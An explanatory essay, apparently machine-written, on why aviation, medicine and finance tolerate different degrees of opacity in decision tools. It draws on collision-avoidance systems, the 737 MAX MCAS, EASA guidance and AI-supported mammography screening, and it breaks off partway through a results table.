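# Why professions differ in how much opacity they tolerate from decision tools

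## What it means to accept a tool that cannot give its reasons

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires a pilot who receives a collision alert to follow it at once, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. US credit rules require lenders to disclose the principal reasons when they refuse an applicant, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* explains.

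A decision tool takes in data about a case and returns an alert, a score or a recommendation. Aviation, medicine, finance, law and the armed forces all use such tools. Many have done well in tests but give users no reasons for a particular output. Some professions require their members to act on the output anyway, while others want an explanation first.

### Opacity and its sources

A tool is opaque to a person when that person cannot trace its output to understandable reasons. The idea goes back to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 called a process opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes these elements to be the steps or states that a person can cite to explain the output, and stresses that they differ from person to person. Opacity therefore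 depends on the person as well as the tool. For example, a complete list of a neural network's connection weights may help an engineer but is no use to a bank clerk.

Humphreys' definition of opacity would suit someone asking how a number was produced, but people who ask why a bank refused them usually want to know whether the grounds were good. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, therefore favours Durán and Formanek's later version, which defines opacity as a person's lack of access to the steps of the justification.

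Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in decision tools: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical skill in the person looking, and the complexity of machine learning algorithms working at scale. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe nearly the same three barriers in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen. For example, a bank may conceal how it decides on loans, publish code that most customers cannot read, or release model weights that even people who can read code cannot interpret.

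Disclosure ends opacity that comes from secrecy, and an expert witness or a training course can make up for missing skill, but neither does much about opacity that comes from complexity. Müller similarly classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge. It is "shallow" when the affected person does not know the reasons but the institution could find them out if it wanted to, "standard" when the system's own analysts do not know what it does, and "deep" when they could not possibly know. A complaint about a "black box" can refer to any of these, and shallow opacity is a choice made by whoever holds the information.

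### Opaque to whom

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Four of them matter most for comparing professions. The designer builds the tool. The certifier tests or audits it, before use or after something has gone wrong (Tomsett and colleagues use the wider word "examiner"). The practitioner is the professional who acts on the output, and the decision subject is the person about whom the practitioner decides. The other two roles belong to staff who feed in the data and to people whose records went into the training. Four of the paper's scenarios fill the main roles like this:

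| Setting | Designer | Practitioner | Decision subject | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | The lender or an outside developer | The lender's senior staff | The applicant | Financial regulator or ombudsman |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Medical software company, with doctors and researchers | The doctor | The patient | Professional medical authority |
| Bail | Legal software company | The judge | The defendant | The defendant's lawyers, on appeal |
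| Military strike or capture | Coalition militaries and contractors | The mission commander | The person identified as the target | Members of a tribunal |

Roles in the scheme are not always fixed or easy to assign. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the doctor or the patient makes the medical decision, because the doctor is responsible for the advice and the patient chooses the treatment. In the bail case, the lawyers become examiners only if there is an appeal.

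Each role calls for different knowledge. In Zednik's loan example, a clerk who operates the system needs to know what to enter under income or date of birth and which output to pass on, while an engineer has to find and change whatever turns the inputs into a risk score. The roles can also conflict, because an applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score, and the lender may fear that applicants who understand the system will game it. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) concludes more generally that institutions should fit explanations to each person's role and govern opacity rather than treat it as a defect.

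### Whether it works, and why it gave this output

Validation is evidence, from tests or from use, that a tool's outputs are accurate enough for a stated task and setting. The US standards institute NIST takes its definition from an international quality standard, which calls for objective evidence that the requirements for "a specific intended use or application" have been met. Because validation applies only to a specific use, a tool can pass for one use and fail for another.

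*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists what an institution must state before it can claim that a tool is valid: what the tool infers, about which population, in what setting, over what period, and what part the output plays in the decision. The institution must also explain where the data came from and whose outcomes they omit. For example, a tool that predicts employees' ratings very well may have learned how managers give ratings rather than how well employees work. The paper treats validation as open to revision and warns against treating it as permanent.

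Validating a tool doesn't require anyone to know why it gave a particular output. That depends on the tool's interpretability, which is the degree to which a person can understand how it reaches its outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes this as the ability "to present in understandable terms to a human". Interpretability and accuracy are separate properties, so a scorecard that adds up five numbers can be easy to understand but badly wrong, and a neural network can be right almost every time while nobody knows how.

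Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the patterns in a whole model, and a local one covers a single output, such as one refused loan. The pilots and the loan applicant in the opening cases get different kinds of explanation. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, pilots in training must show that they understand how the system works, what triggers an alert and where its limits lie. The same guidance expects them to begin responding within five seconds to most alerts that call for a manoeuvre, even if they believe there is no threat. Pilots act on these alerts without being given reasons, but they have studied the system that issues them. The refused applicant gets reasons for one decision but no view of the model, and the lender need not describe how or why a listed factor counted against the applicant.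 The two cases therefore differ in what is left unexplained, and not only in how much opacity people accept.

### Explanations after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation. In a sparse linear model the output is a short sum,

$$x=\sum_{i \in S} c_i\phi_i,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a feature that people understand, such as income, each $c_i$ is its weight, and the set $S$ is small. Feature $i$ contributes exactly $c_i\phi_i$, and anyone can check the addition. A deep neural network offers nothing comparable. Its users often turn to post hoc explanation, an account of an output produced after the fact by a second method that approximates the tool. One such method, LIME, fits a sparse linear model to the network's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a refused applicant it might show that, among very similar applications, the score moved mostly with income.

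An explanation drawn from an approximation of a neural network describes the approximation, which may not match the network. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in using "interpretable" for models that people can understand by design and "explainable" for opaque models that are given a post hoc explanation. They caution that an explanation that doesn't reflect the model's inner workings makes bias in the model harder to expose. For example, a plausible explanation could attribute a decision to an applicant's income when the model mainly used the applicant's address.

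A legible account can also mislead by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output when other available evidence says it is wrong. For example, a doctor might see a fracture on an X-ray but send the patient home because the software marked the image as normal. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) warns that comprehensible explanations can bring on this bias whether or not they are accurate. If so, giving practitioners reasons could make them check less. In aviation, however, pilots are instructed to follow an alert even when they see no threat, which might count as automation bias elsewhere. Whether deference is a mistake depends on how good the tool is compared with the person's own evidence, which has to be determined through validation.

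A validated tool may still fail when the conditions of use differ from those in which it was tested, a problem called distribution shift. The review *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (2025) found studies in which models trained at one institution performed inconsistently at others. Mucsányi and colleagues describe one way this happens. An image classifier may learn to recognise cars by the road behind them, so it passes tests on similar photographs but may fail when the background changes.

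### When an explanation is unnecessary

In the best-known argument about when people can do without reasons, Doshi-Velez and Kim name two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that unacceptable results have no significant consequences. The second is that the problem is "sufficiently well-studied and validated in real applications" for people to trust the system even though it is imperfect. Their examples are advertising servers, the sorting of post by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance. They do not say which condition each example meets, but collision avoidance must meet the second, because a wrong alert can kill people.

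They add that all three systems compute their output without human intervention. That is true, but in the cockpit a pilot carries out the manoeuvre. Collision avoidance is therefore a better test of their claim than a sorting machine, because a trained professional with other sources of information has to defer to the output.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that explanation becomes necessary when a problem is incompletely specified, and it distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers who combine several sensor readings to locate a missile do not know exactly where it is, but they can calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be and reason from there. When a problem is incompletely specified, something that matters was left out of the calculation, and the resulting bias is unquantified.

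Another of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples shows why more testing would not help. Suppose a clinical system recommends treatment to control cholesterol, and its designers ignored whether patients will keep taking the drugs. A larger trial that measures only cholesterol under perfect adherence would give a more precise estimate without narrowing the gap between that measure and the patients' health. Loan approval has a similar gap when the lender's notion of fairness is too abstract to encode in full, or when the lender protects certain groups but overlooks a bias it did not anticipate. Safety is a third case, since for a complex task nobody can list every situation in which the system might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanation is one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

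The safety case is hard to reconcile with the paper's own list, however, because nobody can enumerate every possible encounter between aircraft either. If collision avoidance still counts as well studied, then the difference between a validated problem and an incomplete one is a matter of degree, and this system counts as validated because of its record of use. The paper sets no threshold for how long or varied such a record must be.

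In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues raise a different objection, that the list "lacks recipients". Whether a system needs explaining depends on who would receive the explanation. Members of the public may not care how a postal sorting machine works, but the people who debug it do. Web users increasingly want to know how advertisers profile them. Society at large seldom asks for explanations of collision avoidance, but they are useful to the aviation company, which has to be in control of every situation that might arise. Mucsányi and colleagues still accept the two general conditions.

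The objection improves the argument more than it damages it. Given the roles described above, it means that the same tool can properly be opaque to the practitioner who uses it and open to its designer, though not that every system needs explaining whenever someone is curious. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, separates these needs in its guidance on machine learning, which treats explainability for development and for analysis after operations separately from "operational" explainability. Professions therefore differ in which people can do without reasons, and on what grounds.

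High stakes may well explain why somebody must justify a tool, but they do not determine whether the practitioner or the decision subject needs a justification for each output. Müller observes that demands for justification are highest, and most codified, in legal decisions and safety-critical work, and more relaxed elsewhere. Yet a pilot gets no reasons with a collision alert, where the stakes are about as high as they can be, while a lender has a legal duty to give reasons for its decision on a modest loan.

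### Three proposed causes

The first candidate explanation is outcome feedback, which is later information on whether a decision was right. The hypothesis is that a record of results can take the place of reasons when practitioners get this feedback quickly and reliably, but that practitioners who seldom get it will want to see the reasoning.

In an adversarial challenge, an opposing party who would gain if a tool's output were wrong tests that output, as a defendant's lawyer might try to discredit a risk score. One hypothesis is that practitioners resist opaque tools where they expect such a challenge, because they will have to defend the output with something more specific than the tool's average accuracy.

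The last possible explanation is that professions differ in the rights their decisions affect. Someone who could lose their liberty, or their access to credit on equal terms, may have a claim to reasons for the decision even if the tool were never wrong.

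## Collision alerts in aviation

Large passenger aircraft carry equipment that tracks nearby traffic and, when a collision seems imminent, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited this equipment as an example of a system that needs no explanation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that regulators now require, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and its successor, ACAS X. Both systems have the same set of possible instructions for airline pilots, but they choose among them in very different ways.

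The United States made such equipment compulsory after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and it works independently of controllers, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. It first issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilot spot the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which specifies a manoeuvre and, unlike the traffic alert, must be obeyed.

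### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS runs on rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and calculates when they will be closest together and how far apart they will be then. If the time and the distance both fall below set thresholds, it issues a traffic alert or an advisory.

To choose an advisory, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and then steady acceleration. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft at their closest point. It then runs the same projection for every advisory available in that direction and issues the weakest one that gives enough separation.

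In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet of vertical separation, and descending gives more room than climbing. The options, from weakest to strongest, are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute is the weakest option that achieves 400 feet, so TCAS issues that advisory. The pilot sees the surrounding traffic and the vertical speed to fly, but not the rejected options or their projected separations.

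The real program is much harder to follow than this outline, because many extra rules deal with poor sensor data and unusual encounters. For example, TCAS withholds an advisory when the other aircraft's track is very uncertain. Engineers can read every line of the program and still need extensive analysis to find out how a small change to any rule may affect the collision risk and the number of alerts.

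### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS's rules reflected the airspace of the 1990s, so as traffic grew denser, the system began to produce too many unnecessary alerts, an example of distribution shift. Its interconnected rules also made it difficult to adapt. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a replacement in the early 2010s.

ACAS X uses a table of numbers instead of rules. For each situation the table lists a cost for every available manoeuvre, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest cost. Developers compute the table in advance from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. The model has these parts:

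- A state $s$ describes the situation. For vertical manoeuvres it consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
- An action $a$ is one of the possible advisories, or no advisory.
- A transition probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the chance that state $s'$ comes next. It allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for variable delays in the pilot's response.
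- An immediate cost $c(s,a)$ is very large for a collision and much smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The total cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows, provided the system makes the best choice at each later step:

$$C(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}C(s',a').$$

Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards in time. The costs at the final time step are easy to fill in, because the aircraft either collide or miss. The computer uses those values to work out the costs one step earlier, and repeats this until the table is full.

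In flight, the sensors cannot determine the state exactly, so the tracking software supplies several possible states, each with a probability $b(s)$. ACAS X averages the costs over those states and chooses

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a).$$

Suppose, in an invented case, that an aircraft is climbing and the tracking software puts the other aircraft slightly above it with probability 0.6 and slightly below it with probability 0.4. The table might give these costs:

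| Manoeuvre | Cost if the other aircraft is above (0.6) | Cost if it is below (0.4) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 50 | 5 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 32 |
| Descend | 10 | 90 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42 |

The other aircraft is probably above, and in that case descending would be better. ACAS X still issues a climb, because descending would be far worse if the other aircraft were below. It chooses the climb because it calculates a cost of 32 for climbing and 42 for descending. These figures come from a table in which each cost sums up every later sequence of events that the model allows. Nobody could absorb that in the seconds available. A short explanation such as "traffic probably above" would be true, but it would seem to support descending, which is the wrong manoeuvre.

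Parts of the optimised table might also seem strange to a pilot. In a simplified version with three actions, Katz and colleagues point out a region where a collision is imminent but the best action is no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher.

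The opacity here comes from complexity and lack of time, not secrecy. The industry standards for both systems include the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS and as code in the Julia programming language for ACAS X. Designers and certifiers can inspect the assumptions, the costs and the finished table, while pilots have only the advisory and what they learned about the system in training.

### Evidence in place of reasons

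The case for trusting an advisory rests on years of testing. The developers of ACAS X began with encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft behave near one another. To build them, they picked out the encounters in nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and fitted probability distributions that preserve the links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. The models can generate any number of realistic artificial encounters.

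Developers run the system through these encounters and count near misses, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Near misses are very rare. If the probability were one in a billion, a reliable estimate would take billions of simulated encounters. Testers therefore generate dangerous encounters more often than they naturally occur and give each one correspondingly less weight. They also search for failures, for example by using reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways the system could fail.

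Earlier simulations indicated that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both carry it and both pilots respond to their advisories.

While developing the airliner version of ACAS X, the team flew 279 scripted encounters to check its simulations and hear from pilots. That was far too few encounters to measure such a small risk. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

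Developers also tried to measure whether pilots would accept the system by counting unnecessary alerts, advisories that reversed an earlier one, and advisories that sent an aircraft through the other's altitude, all of which can erode trust. Pilots' and controllers' unions sit on the committees that write the standards, alongside regulators, manufacturers and airlines. Pilots receive advisories without an explanation, but their profession helped decide how the system should weigh safety against disruption. That participation, along with the test results, may partly explain why pilots accept the system.

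Testing continues after deployment. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it automatically broadcasts the details, which regulators, airlines and researchers collect and analyse. Very little of this outcome feedback reaches the individual pilot. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a report from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, recorded 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours. That is roughly one every 7,000 hours, or about one a decade for a pilot who flies 700 hours a year. Few pilots could judge the system from personal experience, even if they were told after each advisory whether it had been necessary.

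Collisions themselves provide even less feedback. Jet transport aircraft now fly more than 75 million hours a year and suffer about one mid-air collision every 650 million hours, or one every eight or nine years. Between 1970 and 2025, their traffic grew eightfold while the collision risk per hour fell by a factor of nearly one hundred. Experts widely credit TCAS with an important part of that improvement, but air traffic control, procedures and training also improved over the same period, so the trend does not show how much TCAS contributed. When pilots follow an advisory and no collision occurs, only a simulation can estimate what would have happened otherwise. If outcome feedback explains why aviation accepts these systems, it must be the feedback that institutions gather from radar, simulations and near misses.

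In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. It was the first mid-air collision involving a jet transport worldwide in nine years. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS performed as intended. They see the accident as a reason to complete the version of ACAS X for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

### Why an advisory outranks the controller

The rule that an advisory takes priority over air traffic control also applies to controllers, who must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they learn that its pilot is responding to an advisory. The main technical reason for the rule is that the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the system with the lower transponder address selects a manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other must then select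 a compatible manoeuvre. The safety of each advisory therefore depends partly on what the other pilot is about to do, which neither pilot can see.

An accident over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 showed the danger of breaking this arrangement. A controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to descend while TCAS advised them to climb, and they followed the controller. The crew of a cargo aircraft followed their TCAS advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. Katz and colleagues also say that TCAS can perform badly when behaviour differs greatly from what its projections assume.

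Coordination cannot be the whole justification, however, because only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined. The pilot's own evidence is also less reliable than it seems. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice on behalf of the international federations of air traffic controllers and airline pilots, warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see outside is the one on the TCAS display. It tells them always to follow the advisory and, if for any reason they decide not to, never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Doing so could make the other aircraft's manoeuvre dangerous.

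### How often pilots comply

Pilots' duty to obey collision advisories does not mean that they accept them, and they do not always comply. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 initial advisories in 12 months of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds because pilots might not have had time to respond. They could assess compliance with only 1,032 of the 1,176, because the other 144 only prohibited certain vertical speeds and the radar data did not give the limits.

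The study first applied industry guidance strictly, comparing each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. By this measure, pilots followed only 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction in response to 34%. FlightGlobal reported nearly the same results from the study's first edition, and the pilots' and controllers' federations called the trend alarming.

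The finding that pilots flew a third of advisories the wrong way is misleading, as the study's own assumptions show. A standard response is five seconds of reaction time followed by an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds, the pilot has been manoeuvring for three seconds and has changed the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues a level-off advisory, it is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute after a perfect response, and the strict method can count that as flying the opposite way.

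In response to such concerns, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method to later editions. It allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration, and asks whether the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the right direction. The results after eight seconds differ greatly:

| Pilot's response | Strict method (1,032 advisories) | Adjusted method (894 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
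| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

By the strict method, pilots' responses also improve with time. Among advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds, pilots had followed 58% by that point and were flying in the opposite direction to 11%. The researchers think the strict method may count too many opposite responses, but they want aircraft recorder data to confirm this. By the adjusted method, about 90% of pilots at least moved in the right direction.

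Compliance was worst for advisories to climb or descend, rather than to level off. Even by the adjusted method, pilots had not responded or had moved the wrong way after eight seconds in 72 of 270 such cases. When the aircraft had been flying level, they made no measurable response in 24 of 38 cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that pilots are slowest to comply when they have to leave a steady flight path.

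Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, so their data cannot show whether a lack of reasons contributed. Most "opposite" responses to advisories to level off were late rather than wrong, and many in the industry believe that pilots wait to level off until they reach the altitude that air traffic control assigned them. Compliance was poor at low altitude, where pilots are commonly believed to ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft, but it was also poor at high altitude, where visual contact is less likely. Visual contact is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. Airline pilots generally complied better than military, cargo and business pilots, which may reflect differences in training or monitoring.

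Non-compliance seems to matter for safety. In close encounters where TCAS advised a descent, aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory, and within 60 feet on average when they did the opposite. But these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively, and the pattern was reversed for some advisories to level off.

The profession's institutions thus accept unexplained advisories more fully than pilots' behaviour suggests. The pilots' federation responded to the study by asking for better training and greater compliance, but not for advisories to include reasons.

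### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots and regulators reacted very differently to collision alerts and to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. It acted automatically, using one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of pilot manuals and training.

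In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crew fought the nose-down movements without knowing what caused them, and all 189 people on board died. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors. It also cited mistaken assumptions during certification about how pilots would react to a malfunction, and a lack of guidance on MCAS that made it harder for crews to respond.

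The logic of MCAS was simple, and its designers understood it. Its opacity was shallow in Müller's terms, because Boeing could have told pilots about the system at any time. TCAS is more complex, but pilots study it in training. Counting only the reasons displayed with each system's outputs would miss this difference.

Disclosure alone would not have made MCAS safe. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin on how to respond to the same symptoms. Ethiopian investigators reported in 2019 that the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not move the tail by hand. MCAS activated again after electric trim was restored, and 157 people died. Before allowing the aircraft to return to service in 2020, the FAA required pilot training and software changes that made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could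 activate. These measures changed the system's design and what pilots knew about it, but did not add explanations for individual activations.

Both TCAS and MCAS depended on assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. EUROCONTROL used automatic reports from TCAS to check the assumptions behind that system against hundreds of real cases, but the error in the MCAS assumptions became clear only through accidents.

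### European rules for machine learning

Neither TCAS nor ACAS X learns during flight, and engineers can check both against a fixed published standard. Neural networks are harder to certify. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing software standards are inadequate because developers of such systems work from data rather than detailed requirements. A certifier can trace a piece of conventional code to the requirement it fulfils, but cannot trace a network's connection weights in the same way.

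In an early test case, researchers trained neural networks to compress ACAS X's large table, then checked the networks with mathematical verification. For example, a verifier can test whether a network always recommends an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other aircraft is below. Such a proof covers every case within its assumptions, which no number of simulations can do, but only for properties that somebody thought to specify.

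EASA proposes a broader approach called learning assurance, which shifts attention to whether the training and test data are correct, complete and representative, and whether the model performs adequately on data it has not seen (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA described the aim as opening the black box "as much as practicable". In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also calls for robustness tests and monitoring after deployment. Developers must define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, so that the evidence applies to a stated use.

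The latest draft of EASA's guidance distinguishes operational explainability from development explainability, and the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises what each involves. Operational explainability gives a system's users the right information, in suitable detail and at the right moment. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a much deeper technical view. A full account of a neural network would be of no use to a pilot in mid-flight, but a crew might need to know that a system is operating outside the conditions its developers tested it for. An investigator might need to reconstruct how the system produced one output.

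EASA applies a related principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without checking them, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The same reasoning applies to collision avoidance, where pilots have no time to verify an advisory and so need reason to trust the system beforehand.

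EASA is still developing these rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and opened a three-month consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). It plans a second proposal to link this general framework to existing aviation rules (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Earlier guidance covered machine learning that assists people or works with them. The new draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

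## Diagnostic and alerting tools in medicine

Doctors are usually free to overrule the software that advises them, whereas pilots must obey a collision advisory. Doctors also tend to have more time, and they can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. An explanation of a particular output would therefore be more useful to a doctor than to a pilot. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether medicine should insist on such explanations or judge software by its results, as it judges drugs.

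Two tools illustrate the dispute. One helps radiologists read mammograms. Nobody can fully interpret its neural network, but a large randomised trial supports its use. The other warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and spread to hundreds of US hospitals before anyone had independently evaluated it.

### The case for accuracy over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known defence of opaque medical tools in 2019. He argues that medical knowledge is too incomplete for doctors to justify decisions the way structural engineers can, though critics of opaque software expect them to. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate their effects.

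Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol making the same point about electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

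The explanations doctors do have are often wrong. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials disproved this. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped early because more of these people were developing lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

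Doctors' judgement can be opaque too. Their patients often differ from those in trials, so doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and much else. They cannot always say what they relied on or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. Anyone with the right data can at least measure how often software is wrong.

London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing is a better reason to trust a tool than an explanation is. Choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". London also thinks that patients care more about whether something works than why, which is consistent with how citizens' juries voted on medical tools.

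London wants regulators to restrict each tool to the tasks for which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants developers to test each tool on data from varied settings and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards.

The argument is strongest against a ban on opaque tools. Hatherley and colleagues accept that aspirin and lithium count against such a ban, but point out that doctors may still have good reason to prefer an interpretable tool when one exists. The charge of lethal prejudice also assumes that interpretability reduces accuracy, since preferring an equally accurate interpretable model would harm nobody. Cynthia Rudin disputes that assumption, especially for structured data such as medical records, and says researchers often don't try to build an interpretable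 model.

### From accurate outputs to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues mainly object that an accurate output helps patients only if doctors respond to it well. People are prone to rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, a tendency called "algorithm aversion". Experts are especially prone to it, as are people who have seen the program make a mistake or who find it opaque. A less accurate tool that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore.

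Doctors also want different things from software. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted a tool to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to flag suspicious areas for them to judge themselves. For the second use, knowing why the tool flagged an area might matter more than the tool's overall accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues add that designers should consider doctors' preference for interpretable tools even if it is a prejudice, because a tool cannot help if doctors do not use it. This is sensible design advice, but good trial results or better training might change the preference. Their point about patients' health is harder to answer, though London could largely accept it. A trial that measures patients' health tests the doctor and the software together, so its results would also reflect the harm done when doctors ignore the software's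 good advice. The two sides disagree most about tools that have not yet had such a trial.

Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that lithium is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on which patients a hospital treats, which machines it uses and how its staff record data. Changes in these conditions, known as distribution shift, can quickly make a software trial out of date, and so can an update to the model. Drug trials can also become out of date, as when bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic, but software trials are more prone to it.

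This difference is a stronger reason for repeated testing than for explanations. Even if everyone understood a model, a hospital would have to check whether it still worked. An explanation might help staff notice a change sooner or find its cause.

### AI reading of screening mammograms

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. They find more cancers than one would, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) described the trial's design and first results.

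The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined what happened next:

- One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
- For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the images without the marks first, then with them.
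- Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the highest 1% of risk for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist always made the final decision. The software scored how suspicious each examination was and sometimes marked the suspicious area, but it did not explain why. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at that part of the image. A low score is harder to check because examinations with low scores don't get a second reader.

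The scores separated women well by their risk of cancer. Radiologists found 244 cancers among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group. Of these, 208 were in the 2,875 examinations that scored 10, and only six were in the more than 30,000 that scored 7 or less.

Those figures leave out cancers that the radiologists missed. Doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so no biopsy result can show whether the decision not to recall them was right. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. The MASAI trial dealt with this by following the women for two years and counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due.

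Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table adds the detection rates from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
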